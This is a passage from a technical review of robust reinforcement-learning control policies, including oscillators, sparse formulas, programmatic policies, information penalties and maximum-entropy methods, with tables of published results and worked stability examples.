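Here $q_i^{\text{des}}$ is the desired angle of joint $i$, $A_i$ is the size of its swing, $c_i$ is the centre of the swing, and $\varphi_i$ sets how far the joint runs ahead of the others. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at speed $\omega_1$ while the sine is positive, which is when the leg swings through the air, and at speed $\omega_2$ otherwise, when the leg pushes against the ground. All joints share these two speeds. This rule uses no measurements, so a computer can work out the whole motion before the robot moves.

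The simulated robots take torques, not angles. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller at each joint does the conversion:

$$\tau_i = k_p\,(q_i^{\text{des}} - q_i) - k_d\,\dot q_i.$$

For Hopper, the oscillator policy has seven parameters to tune: three amplitudes, two phase shifts and two speeds. A linear policy for the same robot has at least 33. Raffin and colleagues chose the gains $k_p$ and $k_d$ separately for each robot and treated the PD controller as part of the robot, as it would be on most real robots.

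They found the numbers with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search. It draws 30 sets of numbers from a normal distribution, runs the robot with each set, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets that earned the highest returns. The search uses only the total return of a run, so delayed rewards don't affect it. A million steps on HalfCheetah took two minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 80 minutes for SAC.

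The table shows average returns over ten seeds. All methods trained for a million steps, except in the triple-training column. The linear policies come from augmented random search.

| Task | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple training | Linear | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 1,241 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
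| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 267 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 2,500 | 444 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The PPO entries for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. The oscillators do best on Swimmer and fall well short of SAC on the other four tasks. On Hopper they score little more than the 1,000 points a robot gets for standing still. One would expect a motion without feedback to struggle with balancing on one leg.

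### Less freedom, or the right form

Raffin and colleagues also removed parts of the equations, which helps to separate the two explanations. Without phase shifts, all joints move in step. Swimmer has two joints and so only one phase shift to learn, but setting it to zero reduced the return from 356 to −82. A swimmer needs a wave that travels along its body, and the remaining parameters cannot produce one, whatever their values.

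Using one speed for both halves of the cycle lowered Hopper's return from 1,241 to 986 and Walker2d's from 1,508 to 1,140, but raised HalfCheetah's slightly, from 2,400 to 2,532. If having fewer parameters were the reason for good performance, the returns should not have fallen. For Swimmer and Hopper, the equations work because they have the freedom the gait requires. However, these returns were measured under nominal conditions, and a form that suits the task is not necessarily robust.

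### Sensor faults and pushes

To test robustness, Raffin and colleagues corrupted the first number in the observation by adding noise to it or fixing it at zero or five. SAC's performance deteriorated quickly, while PPO and the linear policies lost less. The oscillators were unaffected because they don't take that number as input. They did lose performance in a further test, in which the simulator pushed the robot in random directions about 50 times per run with a force of 5 newtons.

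The one-dimensional plant from the earlier examples shows why immunity to sensor faults and helplessness against pushes go together. Suppose the designer has planned a series of actions $\bar u_t$ for the nominal plant. The policy plays them back and adds a correction with gain $k$, based on a sensor with error $v_t$. If $e_t$ is the deviation from the planned motion and $w_t$ a push, then

$$e_{t+1} = (1.2 - bk)\,e_t \;-\; bk\,v_t \;+\; (b-1)\,\bar u_t \;+\; w_t.$$

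With $k = 0$, the sensor error drops out of the equation, but so does the only term that can shrink a deviation, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.38 in twenty steps. With $k = 0.7$ and nominal actuator strength, every deviation halves at each step, but a sensor that reads 0.1 too high makes the plant settle 0.14 too low. The term $(b-1)\,\bar u_t$ represents changed dynamics. A motor of the wrong strength disturbs a fixed motion at every step.

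If the plant settles by itself, with a factor of 0.8 per step instead of 1.2, only about 1 percent of a deviation is left after twenty steps without feedback. Some of the walking robots are probably close to this case, because their PD controllers act like a spring and a damper at each joint.

The oscillating robots were immune to the sensor fault in this test, but a broken joint sensor would disturb them, because their PD controllers read joint angles and speeds. The test left those readings clean. The robots also did not need the corrupted reading. When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on that sensor, it learned to disregard the reading and largely kept its performance. SAC's fragility in the test therefore came at least partly from training with a perfect sensor, and not only from the size of its network.

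### From simulation to a real robot

The strongest evidence for the oscillators comes from a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs between its motors and limbs. The simulator modelled the springs but not the motors' dynamics, so the real robot differed from it in ways that neither policy had been trained for. Both policies commanded joint angles 60 times a second and were rewarded only for distance covered.

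| Policy | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 95% |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 35% |

The simpler policy lost less performance than SAC in the move from simulation to the real robot and also performed better there, so it is more robust by either measure. SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands, which the simulated motors could follow but the real ones could not. A slow sine wave cannot change that quickly, whatever values the search picks for it, so the simpler policy could not fail in this way.

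It is less clear how far the result extends. Raffin and colleagues made ten test runs with each method and deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulator or penalising jerky commands. They do not claim that SAC would still fail with those remedies. They also consider feedback essential when a robot has to recover from a fall or pursue a changing goal, and recommend combining it with oscillators.

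### A linear part and a network

One way to keep feedback while still guiding its form is to add two policies together. *Structured Control Nets*, as the design is known, compute

$$a_t = \underbrace{W o_t + c}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{f(o_t)}_{\text{small network}}.$$

*Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports faster learning, higher final returns and better generalisation than a standard network, with fewer parameters. If $f$ has two layers of 16 units, a Hopper policy of this kind has about 550 parameters, roughly a tenth as many as a network with two layers of 64.

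*Recurrent Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps the linear part and replaces $f$ with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. According to the paper, the linear part provides local control and the network provides global control. This is consistent with how linear policies behave on the standard tasks, where a robot repeating the same stride visits only a small region of states.

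Adding a linear part doesn't restrict what the policy can represent, because $f$ can learn to cancel it. Any gain must come from making linear feedback easy to find during training, a soft preference of the kind Wilson recommends. Zhao and colleagues found that the smaller version of such a policy usually did better, but their comparison concerns the size of $f$ and doesn't settle how much the linear part contributes to robustness.

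Structure can also make a policy more elaborate. In *MPC-Inspired Neural Network Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, Pereira, Fan and colleagues (2018) built networks that imitate model predictive control. At each step, the network tests many randomly altered versions of its previous plan in a learned model and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better. It then carries out the first action of the new plan. Their results on three tasks suggest that recurrent policies of this type cope better with disturbances and modelling errors. These policies have more parts than a plain network, so the benefit, if real, can't come from having less freedom.

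### Policies as short formulas

A formula with a few terms is more flexible than a sine wave and still short enough to read. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026), in *SD-DPC*, find such formulas by starting from a dictionary of candidate functions and discarding most of them:

1. Fit a model of the plant to recorded trajectories.
2. Write the policy as a weighted sum of every function in the dictionary, which contains a constant, the measured variables, their squares and products, and sines and cosines.
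3. Run the policy in the model for 50 or 100 steps, and adjust the weights to reduce the cost plus a penalty on the total size of the weights.
4. At regular intervals, delete every term whose weight has fallen below a threshold.
5. Once the set of terms stops changing, adjust the remaining weights again without the penalty.

They compared the resulting formula with a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the same model. A third policy used the same terms as the formula, but its weights were chosen to imitate the network's actions. The three simulated tasks were holding the levels in two connected water tanks, calming an oscillator that swings by itself, and steering a point around an obstacle. The table gives the average error over 500 new scenarios, in thousandths.

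| Task | Terms kept | Formula | Network | Same terms, imitating the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks | 6 | 0.012 | 0.144 | 0.209 |
| Oscillator | 3 | 49.9 | 41.0 | 96.8 |
| Obstacle | 12 | 4.75 | 0.298 | 62.6 |

The formula's error is far smaller than the network's on the tanks, similar on the oscillator and much larger on the obstacle task. The last column shows the effect of training separately from that of form, because the imitating policy has the same terms and number of weights as the formula. Its error is 2 to 17 times as large as the formula's, and it entered the obstacle in 60.8 percent of runs, against 0.2 percent for the formula. The network it copied passed very close to the obstacle, and small copying errors took the imitator into states where it copied the network less accurately. A suitable form with few parameters therefore also needs suitable weights.

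The new scenarios in these tests changed the starting points and targets but not the plant, and the fitted models were almost exact. The table therefore gives no direct evidence about changed dynamics, but an engineer can use a short formula to work out some of the effects of such changes on paper.

If the oscillator has position $x$ and velocity $v$, its acceleration is

$$\dot v = u - x + \mu v - \mu x^2 v,$$

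with $\mu = 1$ in training, and the learned formula is $u = -0.987x - 2.886v + 0.272x^2v$. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa use the energy-like quantity $E = \tfrac12(1.987x^2 + v^2)$ to prove that the oscillator comes to rest. Its rate of change is

$$\dot E = (\mu - 2.886)\,v^2 - (\mu - 0.272)\,x^2v^2,$$

which is never positive at $\mu = 1$. The same line holds for every $\mu$ between 0.272 and 2.886. The formula is therefore certain to calm an oscillator whose parameter is nearly three times its nominal value, or little more than a quarter of it. The proof assumes that the controller acts continuously and that the force stays within its limits, but it covers a whole range of dynamics without a single test run.

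For the tanks, the pump command is

$$u_1 = 0.620\,r + 1.466\cos 2x_1 + 2.142\cos 2x_2 - 3.494\cos 2r,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the levels and $r$ is the target. Suppose that deposits halve the rate at which both tanks drain. Setting inflow equal to outflow shows that, for a target of 0.50, the levels would settle at about 0.53. The formula corrects most of the change but leaves a steady error, since it has no record of past errors.

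Short formulas can still react strongly to small changes in their inputs. On the tank task, a change of 0.01 in the measured levels can alter the commands, which each range from 0 to 1, by up to 0.12.

### A sparse policy with uncertain parameters

In *HypEMBER*, Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2026) tested a sparse policy given wrong physical parameters, as a baseline for their own method. They replaced the policy network of the TD3 algorithm with a polynomial that keeps only a few terms. The policy receives the plant's physical parameter as an input. The tests add an error of up to 40 percent to this input, noise of up to 40 percent to the measurements, or both. Training included neither kind of error.

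In the first task, the policy has to calm a chaotic equation that describes flame fronts and thin liquid films. A parameter $\mu$ sets the strength of an outside force. Training used values from −0.225 to 0.225, and tests drew from the slightly wider range of −0.25 to 0.25. Errors in $\mu$ affected the polynomial less than they affected any other policy, because its weights on $\mu$ were close to zero and it hardly used the parameter. The polynomial also controlled the equation poorly even in training, so its small loss is weak evidence of robustness. It averaged −186 in training, against −208 for the TD3 network and −83 for *HypEMBER*. The spread across seeds was too large for the gap between −186 and −208 to mean much.

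The results are more favourable to the polynomial on the second task, steering a particle through a swirling flow. The polynomial coped with measurement noise of up to 20 percent, while the TD3 network lost performance from 5 percent onwards. The polynomial's training return was also slightly better, at −69 against −77. On the flame equation, though, the TD3 network maintained its performance with up to 20 percent noise, so the polynomial's advantage under noise appeared on only one of the two tasks.

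At high noise levels, the best policies on both tasks were far from sparse. *HypEMBER* and another method each train several networks and combine their actions. *HypEMBER* also uses extra networks to generate the policy's weights from the physical parameter. It scored −29 in training on the second task.

### Programs against networks

Some researchers express a policy as a short program with conditions and loops. Several studies between 2018 and 2021 found that such programs kept working in new conditions where neural networks failed. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) reran these comparisons and found that the programs and networks had often differed in ways other than their form.

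In the racing simulator TORCS, the programs switch between PID controllers according to conditions such as the car's distance from the centre line. Three programs trained on one track completed laps on new tracks, while three networks crashed on all of them. The networks were also much faster on the training tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the problem and changed the reward to

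$$r = \beta\,V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. The original reward has $\beta = 1$. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ makes speed worth less compared with staying in the middle.

Of 30 networks trained this way on the easier track, 13 learned to complete a lap. Ten of these also completed one new track, and nine completed another. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks succeeded, but all four then completed both new tracks. Their average lap times there were 3:13 and 2:46, compared with 3:16 and 3:19 for the programs. Failures on the training track don't count against generalisation, because a user would notice and discard those networks. The networks' earlier crashes therefore came largely from behaviour they had learned from the reward.

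In Karel, a simulated robot moves around a grid and handles markers. Programs could check only the neighbouring cells, while the network that failed on larger grids had read the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a plain network the same local view as the programs, plus its own last action. On four of five tasks, it scored perfectly on both the small training grids and grids of 100 by 100. The local view alone was not enough, since an earlier, more complicated network with memory also had that view and mostly failed even on the small grids.

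| Task | What the neural policy received | What still differed | Result in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | a reward that favours caution | the programs came from training with the original reward | most networks that learned the training track also completed the new ones |
| Karel | a local view and its last action | the programs could use loops | the network matched or beat the programs on all five tasks |
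| Parking | no special changes | the training method | neither was reliable |
| Sparse maze | a network with memory | a language model wrote the program | only the program succeeded |

In the parking task, a car has to leave a space between two others. The gap was 12 to 13.5 units long in training and 11 to 12 in the tests. The programs solved 26 percent of training cases and 16 percent of test cases, while the networks solved 86 and 18 percent. The programs' success rate fell far less, but the networks still did slightly better in the tests. However, two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. An operator who can pick out the best policy would therefore prefer the programs, but would have little reason to prefer either type if they had to use whichever policy training produced.

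Programs win most clearly in a maze with so few walls that the robot has to remember where it has been. A language model wrote a program that performs a breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, and it works on mazes of any size. The network failed even on the small training mazes, so its score on large ones isn't evidence about generalisation. The comparison was also uneven, because breadth-first search probably appeared many times in the language model's training data, and the method assumes that the searcher can jump between distant cells, which a robot can't do.

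The programs' advantage is narrower than the early studies suggested. In two of the three published comparisons, it mostly disappeared once the networks had a suitable reward or suitable inputs. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better than networks where a task needs an explicit data structure, and point out that people can read and check programs more easily. Only TORCS and the parking task involve anything like continuous control, and there the track and the parking gap changed while the cars' dynamics stayed the same.

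### A threshold rule for servers

The programs and formulas above came out of a search. In many plants, the competitor is a rule that an engineer wrote down and adjusted. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, compared such a rule with six reinforcement learning algorithms on a simulated computing service, which has to run enough copies of a program to handle incoming requests. The rule aims to keep the processors 70 percent busy:

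$$\text{copies needed} = \left\lceil \text{present copies} \times \frac{\text{processor use in percent}}{70} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, and the result has to lie between 1 and 10. If the load divides evenly among the copies, this proportion gives the right number directly. The learned policies had two layers of 256 units and had to discover the relationship from 50,000 training steps on a randomly wandering workload. Zhang and colleagues then tested them, without further training, on that workload and five others, with five seeds each.

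Among the controllers that worked acceptably, the rule had the lowest cost on all six workloads. DDPG cost less but always ran a single copy of the service, which left it overloaded. The table compares the rule with PPO and SAC. A violation is a step on which responses were too slow or too many requests failed. Some published violation counts exceed the number of steps in a run, so only their ratios are safe to use.

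| Workload | Violations: rule | Violations: PPO | Violations: SAC | Extra cost of PPO | Extra cost of SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| Steadily rising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
| Wandering (training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Random bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

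On the three predictable workloads, the rule was as reliable as the learned policies and cheaper. Under random bursts, it had more than twice as many violations as PPO. The rule reacts only after processor use has risen, and even at 100 percent use it can raise the number of copies by only 43 percent per decision, before rounding. If requests jump from 50 to 300 a minute, it takes three decisions, or 45 seconds, to go from one copy to the four needed. In Zhang and colleagues' averages, the rule had the fewest violations on the sudden spike, although they credit the learned policies with an advantage there too.

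Zhang and colleagues attribute the learned policies' success under bursts to acting ahead of time. Another possible explanation is that the learned policies ran more copies, averaging 2.7 to 3.8 compared with 2.0 to 3.0 for the rule. A rule with a target of 50 or 60 percent would also have spare capacity and cost more. Zhang and colleagues tested only the 70 percent target, so the comparison doesn't show whether a learned policy offers a better trade-off than a rule with a different target.

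A computing service is also an easier case for a rule than most physical plants. In the simulator, new copies of the service start working almost at once, and processor use is a good measure of the load. A heating network may take hours to respond, and its operator may not be able to measure the quantity that matters. The tests changed the demand on the service but not how it responded to a given load, so they did not test changed dynamics.

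Zhang and colleagues say the rule performs steadily because it doesn't train on any distribution of workloads and so can't overfit to one. This is only partly right, because the rule's 70 percent target is itself fitted to data. It is a common production setting that people settled on after running many services. The target suited this simulator unusually well because the designers set the processor response so that the rule would add a copy at about 100 requests a minute for each running copy. On a service with a different response, an engineer might have to adjust the target again, although finding one number takes far less data than retraining a network.

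## Policies that use little information or react gently

Oscillators, short formulas and threshold rules are simple because a designer restricted their form. A designer can instead keep a large network and penalise it during training, either for using a lot of information from the sensors or for reacting strongly to small changes in their readings. The resulting policy may have many thousands of parameters and still use its observations in a simple way.

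### A price on information

Training with an information penalty maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \beta\, I,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between observation and action, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the sensor readings, and $\beta$ is its price. With $\beta = 0$, this is ordinary training.

Calculating $I$ exactly for a neural network is rarely possible. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore split the policy in two. An encoder turns each observation $o$ into a short list of random numbers $z$, and a second network chooses the action from $z$ alone. The action can't reveal more about the observation than $z$ does, so limiting $z$ is enough. The charge at each step is

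$$D\big(p(z \mid o)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big),$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output and a fixed normal distribution. On average, this charge is at least as large as the mutual information between $o$ and $z$. An encoder whose output has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whatever the sensors read incurs no charge. Reducing the standard deviation of one number in $z$ to 0.1 costs at least 2.6 bits per step. A signal therefore stays precise only if it adds more to the return than it costs.

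If a policy ignores a sensor, a fault in that sensor can't change its actions. The argument is less direct for changed dynamics, because a heavier body also alters the readings that the policy does use. The hope is that ordinary training picks up details peculiar to the nominal plant, and that a penalty on using information removes these first. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, used a similar penalty on grid worlds and video-game levels. They acknowledge that compression doesn't guarantee robustness when the data shift, but expect it to help in most tasks because the underlying mechanism, such as the laws of physics, stays the same. With a new payload, the same laws hold but parameters such as mass change.

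The argument fails if an ignored signal starts to matter. Suppose the simulated motors deliver the same torque at every temperature. The temperature reading is then useless, and the penalty trains the policy to ignore it. If the real motors weaken as they heat up, the reading becomes useful, but the policy still ignores it.

Too high a penalty on information use can also leave a policy with too little information for control. In the one-dimensional plant from the earlier examples, uncertainty about the deviation grows by 20 percent per step, and one bit of measurement can at best halve it. Every stabilising controller therefore needs at least $\log_2 1.2 = 0.26$ bits per step. If the growth factor increases from 1.2 to 1.5, the minimum becomes 0.58 bits. A policy limited to 0.3 bits per step might be able to stabilise the nominal plant, but not the changed one.

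### Information limits under changed dynamics

A large penalty at the start of training stops a policy from learning anything, because it outweighs the little reward the policy has found so far. Lu and colleagues therefore started with $\beta = 0$ and raised it gradually. They compared the resulting policies with ordinary PPO policies on three tasks. Both kinds trained on varied dynamics, so the comparison shows what the penalty adds to such training.

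| Task | What varied | Training range | Test range | Effect of the information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | push force | 7 to 13 | 1 to 40 | success in almost all settings, while PPO failed at unseen pole lengths |
| CartPole | pole length | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 to 1.7 | (tested together with force) |
| HalfCheetah | torso density | 750 to 1,000 | 50 to 2,000 | higher return in most settings, especially at low density |
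| Humanoid | mass and joint damping, relative to nominal | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.55 | about 30 percent higher average return in unseen settings |

On HalfCheetah, both kinds of policy lost performance outside the training range. In a further test on CartPole, with forces of 80 and 160 and pole lengths of 1.7, 3.4 and 6.8, the information-limited policy scored more than 195 out of 200 in all six combinations.

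Three of these six settings are less extreme than they look. If the pole's mass stays the same, the angular acceleration from a push is proportional to force divided by length. That ratio ran from 13 to 29 in training and is between 12 and 24 in these three settings. A long pole also falls more slowly, which gives the controller more time. The other three settings, with ratios from 47 to 94, are better evidence of generalisation.

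The results depend heavily on $\beta$. On CartPole, the number of unseen settings that the policy could handle rose as $\beta$ increased, then dropped sharply. The 30 percent gain on Humanoid is for a well-chosen $\beta$, and the graph showing this gain ranks values of $\beta$ by return in the unseen settings. An engineer who doesn't know how a plant will change can't choose $\beta$ that way.

Lu and colleagues also warn that the encoder's randomness could occasionally produce an unusual $z$, leading to a wrong action. Reducing the randomness when the policy is used would prevent this but might lower performance.

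### Robust Predictable Control

A charge for each observation on its own ignores the fact that most readings are partly predictable from the previous ones. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charge only for the part that the policy's own model failed to predict. Each step works as follows:

1. The encoder $\phi$ turns the observation into $z_t$, and the policy chooses the action $a_t$ from it.
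2. A learned model $m$ uses $z_t$ and $a_t$ to predict the distribution of $z_{t+1}$.
3. The next observation arrives, and the encoder produces its own distribution for $z_{t+1}$.
4. The training program reduces the reward according to the difference:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \lambda\left[\log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1})\right].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of information, which the program adjusts until the policy meets an information limit set by the designer. If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, the policy uses an average of zero bits when the prediction is exact, 0.72 bits when it is off by one standard deviation, and 2.9 bits when it is off by two.

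Actions affect how predictable the next state is, so the penalty on information use changes behaviour as well as the use of sensors. In a simulated driving task, policies with small information budgets overtook fewer cars. When overtaking was impossible, a policy with a small budget stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front. Information use rose within 15 metres of another car, where the policy had to react to small movements.

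Predicting the next $z$ also worked better when information was tightly limited. On a walking task at 0.3 bits per observation, the method reached a return of 3,562. A recurrent network with an information penalty reached 1,978, and two methods that penalised the information in each observation separately reached about 530. These results did not require a small network. The encoder and the policy each had two layers of 256 units, for a total of more than 150,000 parameters on HalfCheetah.

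The robustness tests used policies that had not met the disturbances in training.

| Disturbance | Robot | Information per observation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations missing at random | HalfCheetah, Walker2d | 0.1 bits, 3.0 bits | similar to other methods with none missing, better with many missing |
| A harmful change to the robot's state | Ant | 0.3 bits | withstood larger changes than an unrestricted policy |
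| Harmful errors in every observation | Ant | several budgets | smaller budgets gave higher returns |
| Heavier body or less friction | Ant | 0.3 and 3.0 bits | both did better than an unrestricted policy at large changes |

Eysenbach and colleagues present these results as curves, so the exact size of each advantage is hard to state. The harmful changes to Ant's state flipped the robot over when its policy used 3 bits or more, but not when it used fewer.

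The tests of mass and friction used much larger changes than earlier studies because ordinary training already coped with the smaller ones. The penalty may therefore help little when changes are moderate. Policies with small budgets also often earn less reward on the training task, which the paper describes as probably unavoidable.

The missing-observation test is weaker evidence about changed dynamics. When a reading is missing, the policy uses the model's prediction instead, which is good because the robot hasn't changed. On a heavier robot, the same model would predict wrongly, much like the estimator in Doyle's example. When readings arrive, the policy acts on the encoder's output alone, so an outdated model does no direct harm.

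The paper also proves that running the policy entirely on its model's predictions loses at most

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$$

in expected return, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $C$ is the information used over the whole run, in natural units. No policy can lose more than $R_{\max}$ if rewards are positive, so the bound is informative only when $C$ is below 2, or about 2.9 bits. A policy that uses 0.3 bits per observation exceeds this after ten steps.

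### A theorem about random actions

The more random an action is, the less it reveals about the observation. Eysenbach and colleagues show that maximum-entropy training, which underlies SAC, is a special case of their information penalty. It maximises

$$J(\pi; p, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}_\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $p$ is the dynamics and the entropy $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Zhao and colleagues' entropy bonus for PPO, which raised scores under changed parameters, is a close relative.

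Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, explain part of this effect with a theorem. Take $\alpha = 1$ and replace the reward with a pessimistic version,

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t, a_t) + \mathcal{H}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Then, for a certain set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}$ of changed dynamics,

$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal{P}}} J(\pi; \tilde p, r) \;\ge\; T \exp\big(J(\pi; p, \bar r)\big).$$

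Maximum-entropy training on $\bar r$ under the nominal dynamics therefore raises a lower bound on the worst-case objective. That objective still includes the entropy bonus, but a corollary gives the same lower bound for the return without that bonus when an adversary may alter both the reward and the dynamics within stated sets.

The logarithm makes the reward pessimistic because it penalises low values heavily. Rewards of 1 and 9 have a higher mean than two rewards of 4, but a lower mean logarithm (1.10 against 1.39). Training on $\bar r$ therefore favours a steady reward over a variable one. The second term favours states where the plant itself is noisy, which leave an adversary less to exploit.

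The theorem assumes that the reward is always positive and that the next state has finite entropy. The standard MuJoCo tasks violate both assumptions. A Hopper that falls backwards can receive a negative reward, and because the simulator is deterministic and the state space is continuous, the entropy of the next state is minus infinity. People who run SAC on these tasks also use the ordinary reward instead of $\bar r$. The theorem therefore makes robustness on these tasks more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

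### Which disturbances the theorem covers

The covered set contains the dynamics $\tilde p$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \iint \frac{p(s' \mid s_t, a')}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t, a')}\, da'\, ds'\right] \le \epsilon.$$

The ratio is large where the changed plant rarely produces a next state that the nominal plant often produces. An adversary can use the budget $\epsilon$ on a large change in a few states or small changes in many. For policies with discrete actions, $\epsilon$ is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a larger guaranteed budget.

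Eysenbach and Levine work through a plant whose state and action both lie between −10 and 10 and whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The adversary increases this to $\sqrt 2$ and shifts every next state by $c$. Working out the integral gives a contribution of $\tfrac12 c^2 + 4.6$ per step. (The constant printed in the paper is about 1 higher, apparently because a root sign is missing.)

If the dynamics don't change, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and each step contributes $\log(20 \times 20) = 6.0$. By this measure, the noisier plant, even with a shift of 1.6, is closer to the nominal plant than the nominal plant is to itself. The set therefore isn't a neighbourhood of the nominal plant, and an engineer can't translate it into a statement such as "safe with up to 20 percent more mass". Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from the usual ones in robust control, and that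 maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over the usual sets.

Their experiments are easier to interpret. They trained on nominal masses with five random seeds and tested on changed masses. With a large entropy coefficient, maximum-entropy training matched or beat two methods designed for robustness. One of these, NR-MDP, did worse than ordinary training in the *RRLS* comparison, so it is a fairly weak baseline.

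In another test, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a program searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. When the displacement was small, the ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and beyond that neither did. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary policy always took the same one. In a puck-pushing task, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient still succeeded when the puck was suddenly displaced, so a small entropy bonus may give little protection.

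### Tasks that need precision

Random actions are risky where only a narrow range of actions works. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a two-step task in which every action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, where a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −20. A positive first action leads to a bad state, where every action gives −1.

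With $\alpha = 1$, the value that maximum-entropy training assigns to a state is the logarithm of the integral of $e^r$ over the available actions. Leaving out the small discount for later rewards, this gives

$$V_{\text{good}} \approx 1 + \ln 0.2 = -0.61, \qquad V_{\text{bad}} = -1 + \ln 2 = -0.31.$$

The bad state has the higher value because all its actions are equally good, which allows the policy to be completely random there. SAC learned to go to the bad state, and PPO learned to go to the good one. More training would not help, because the bad state is better under SAC's objective.

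SAC's choice is a mistake only if the real actuator is precise enough. If the actuator misses the narrow range more than 9.5 percent of the time, the good state earns less than −1 on average, and the bad state is the better choice. The entropy bonus in effect makes SAC choose as if actuators were imprecise, which lowers its return when they are precise.

The same paper reports an experiment on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a path. SAC quickly learned to fly with simplified dynamics but always failed with a more realistic model, on which PPO could succeed. Since SAC trained on the realistic model, the experiment shows a failure to learn, not a loss of performance after a change. It still matters for anyone who wants to use a large entropy coefficient for robustness, because the policy may fail to learn on the plants that need precise control.

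### Smoothing the policy

The product of the norms of a neural network's weight matrices is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) use this product to connect random actions with gentle reactions. They trained PPO policies to control chaotic systems with an entropy bonus, which rewards random actions, using ten policies at each of five bonus strengths. They then added noise to the observations. They report that the bonus was related to robustness against noise, and that measures such as this product could describe the relationship. The tests did not change the systems' dynamics.

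A designer can also penalise steepness directly, by adding $\lambda\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$ to the training loss of a network $f$. If $f$ is the policy, this reduces how strongly actions react to observations. In the one-dimensional plant, a hard limit on the gain $k$ serves the same purpose. Training on the nominal plant pushes the gain up towards 1.2, so with a limit below 1.2, the gain ends up at the limit.

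| Limit on the gain | Actuator strengths that keep the plant stable (nominal = 1) |
|---|---|
| none ($k = 1.2$) | 0.17 to 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 4.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 to 8.80 |
| 0 | none |

Lowering the limit protects the plant against stronger actuators but makes it more vulnerable to weaker ones. With a limit of 0.25, the plant becomes unstable if the motor loses a quarter of its strength. A policy that does nothing is perfectly smooth, but it can't stabilise the plant at any actuator strength.

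### Smoothing the critic

The penalty can instead apply to the critic, which estimates future return. PPO uses these estimates to help determine which actions to make more likely. Smoothing the critic can affect the plant only through the trained policy.

Chen and colleagues, whose grid of masses and frictions was used to define ρ-robustness, combined a smoothed critic with a form of worst-case training. After each simulated step, their program searches a small box around the next state for the point where the critic estimates the lowest return, then trains the policy as if the plant had moved to that point. A critic network can have steep dips that don't correspond to any real danger, and the search will find them, so the program also penalises the critic's slope to make these dips shallower.

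On Cartpole and Ant, they tested the search with and without the smoothed critic. The table shows returns for one size of search box under nominal conditions and in the worst cell of the grid's outermost ring.

| Method | Ant, nominal | Ant, worst outer cell | Ant, loss | Cartpole, nominal | Cartpole, worst outer cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
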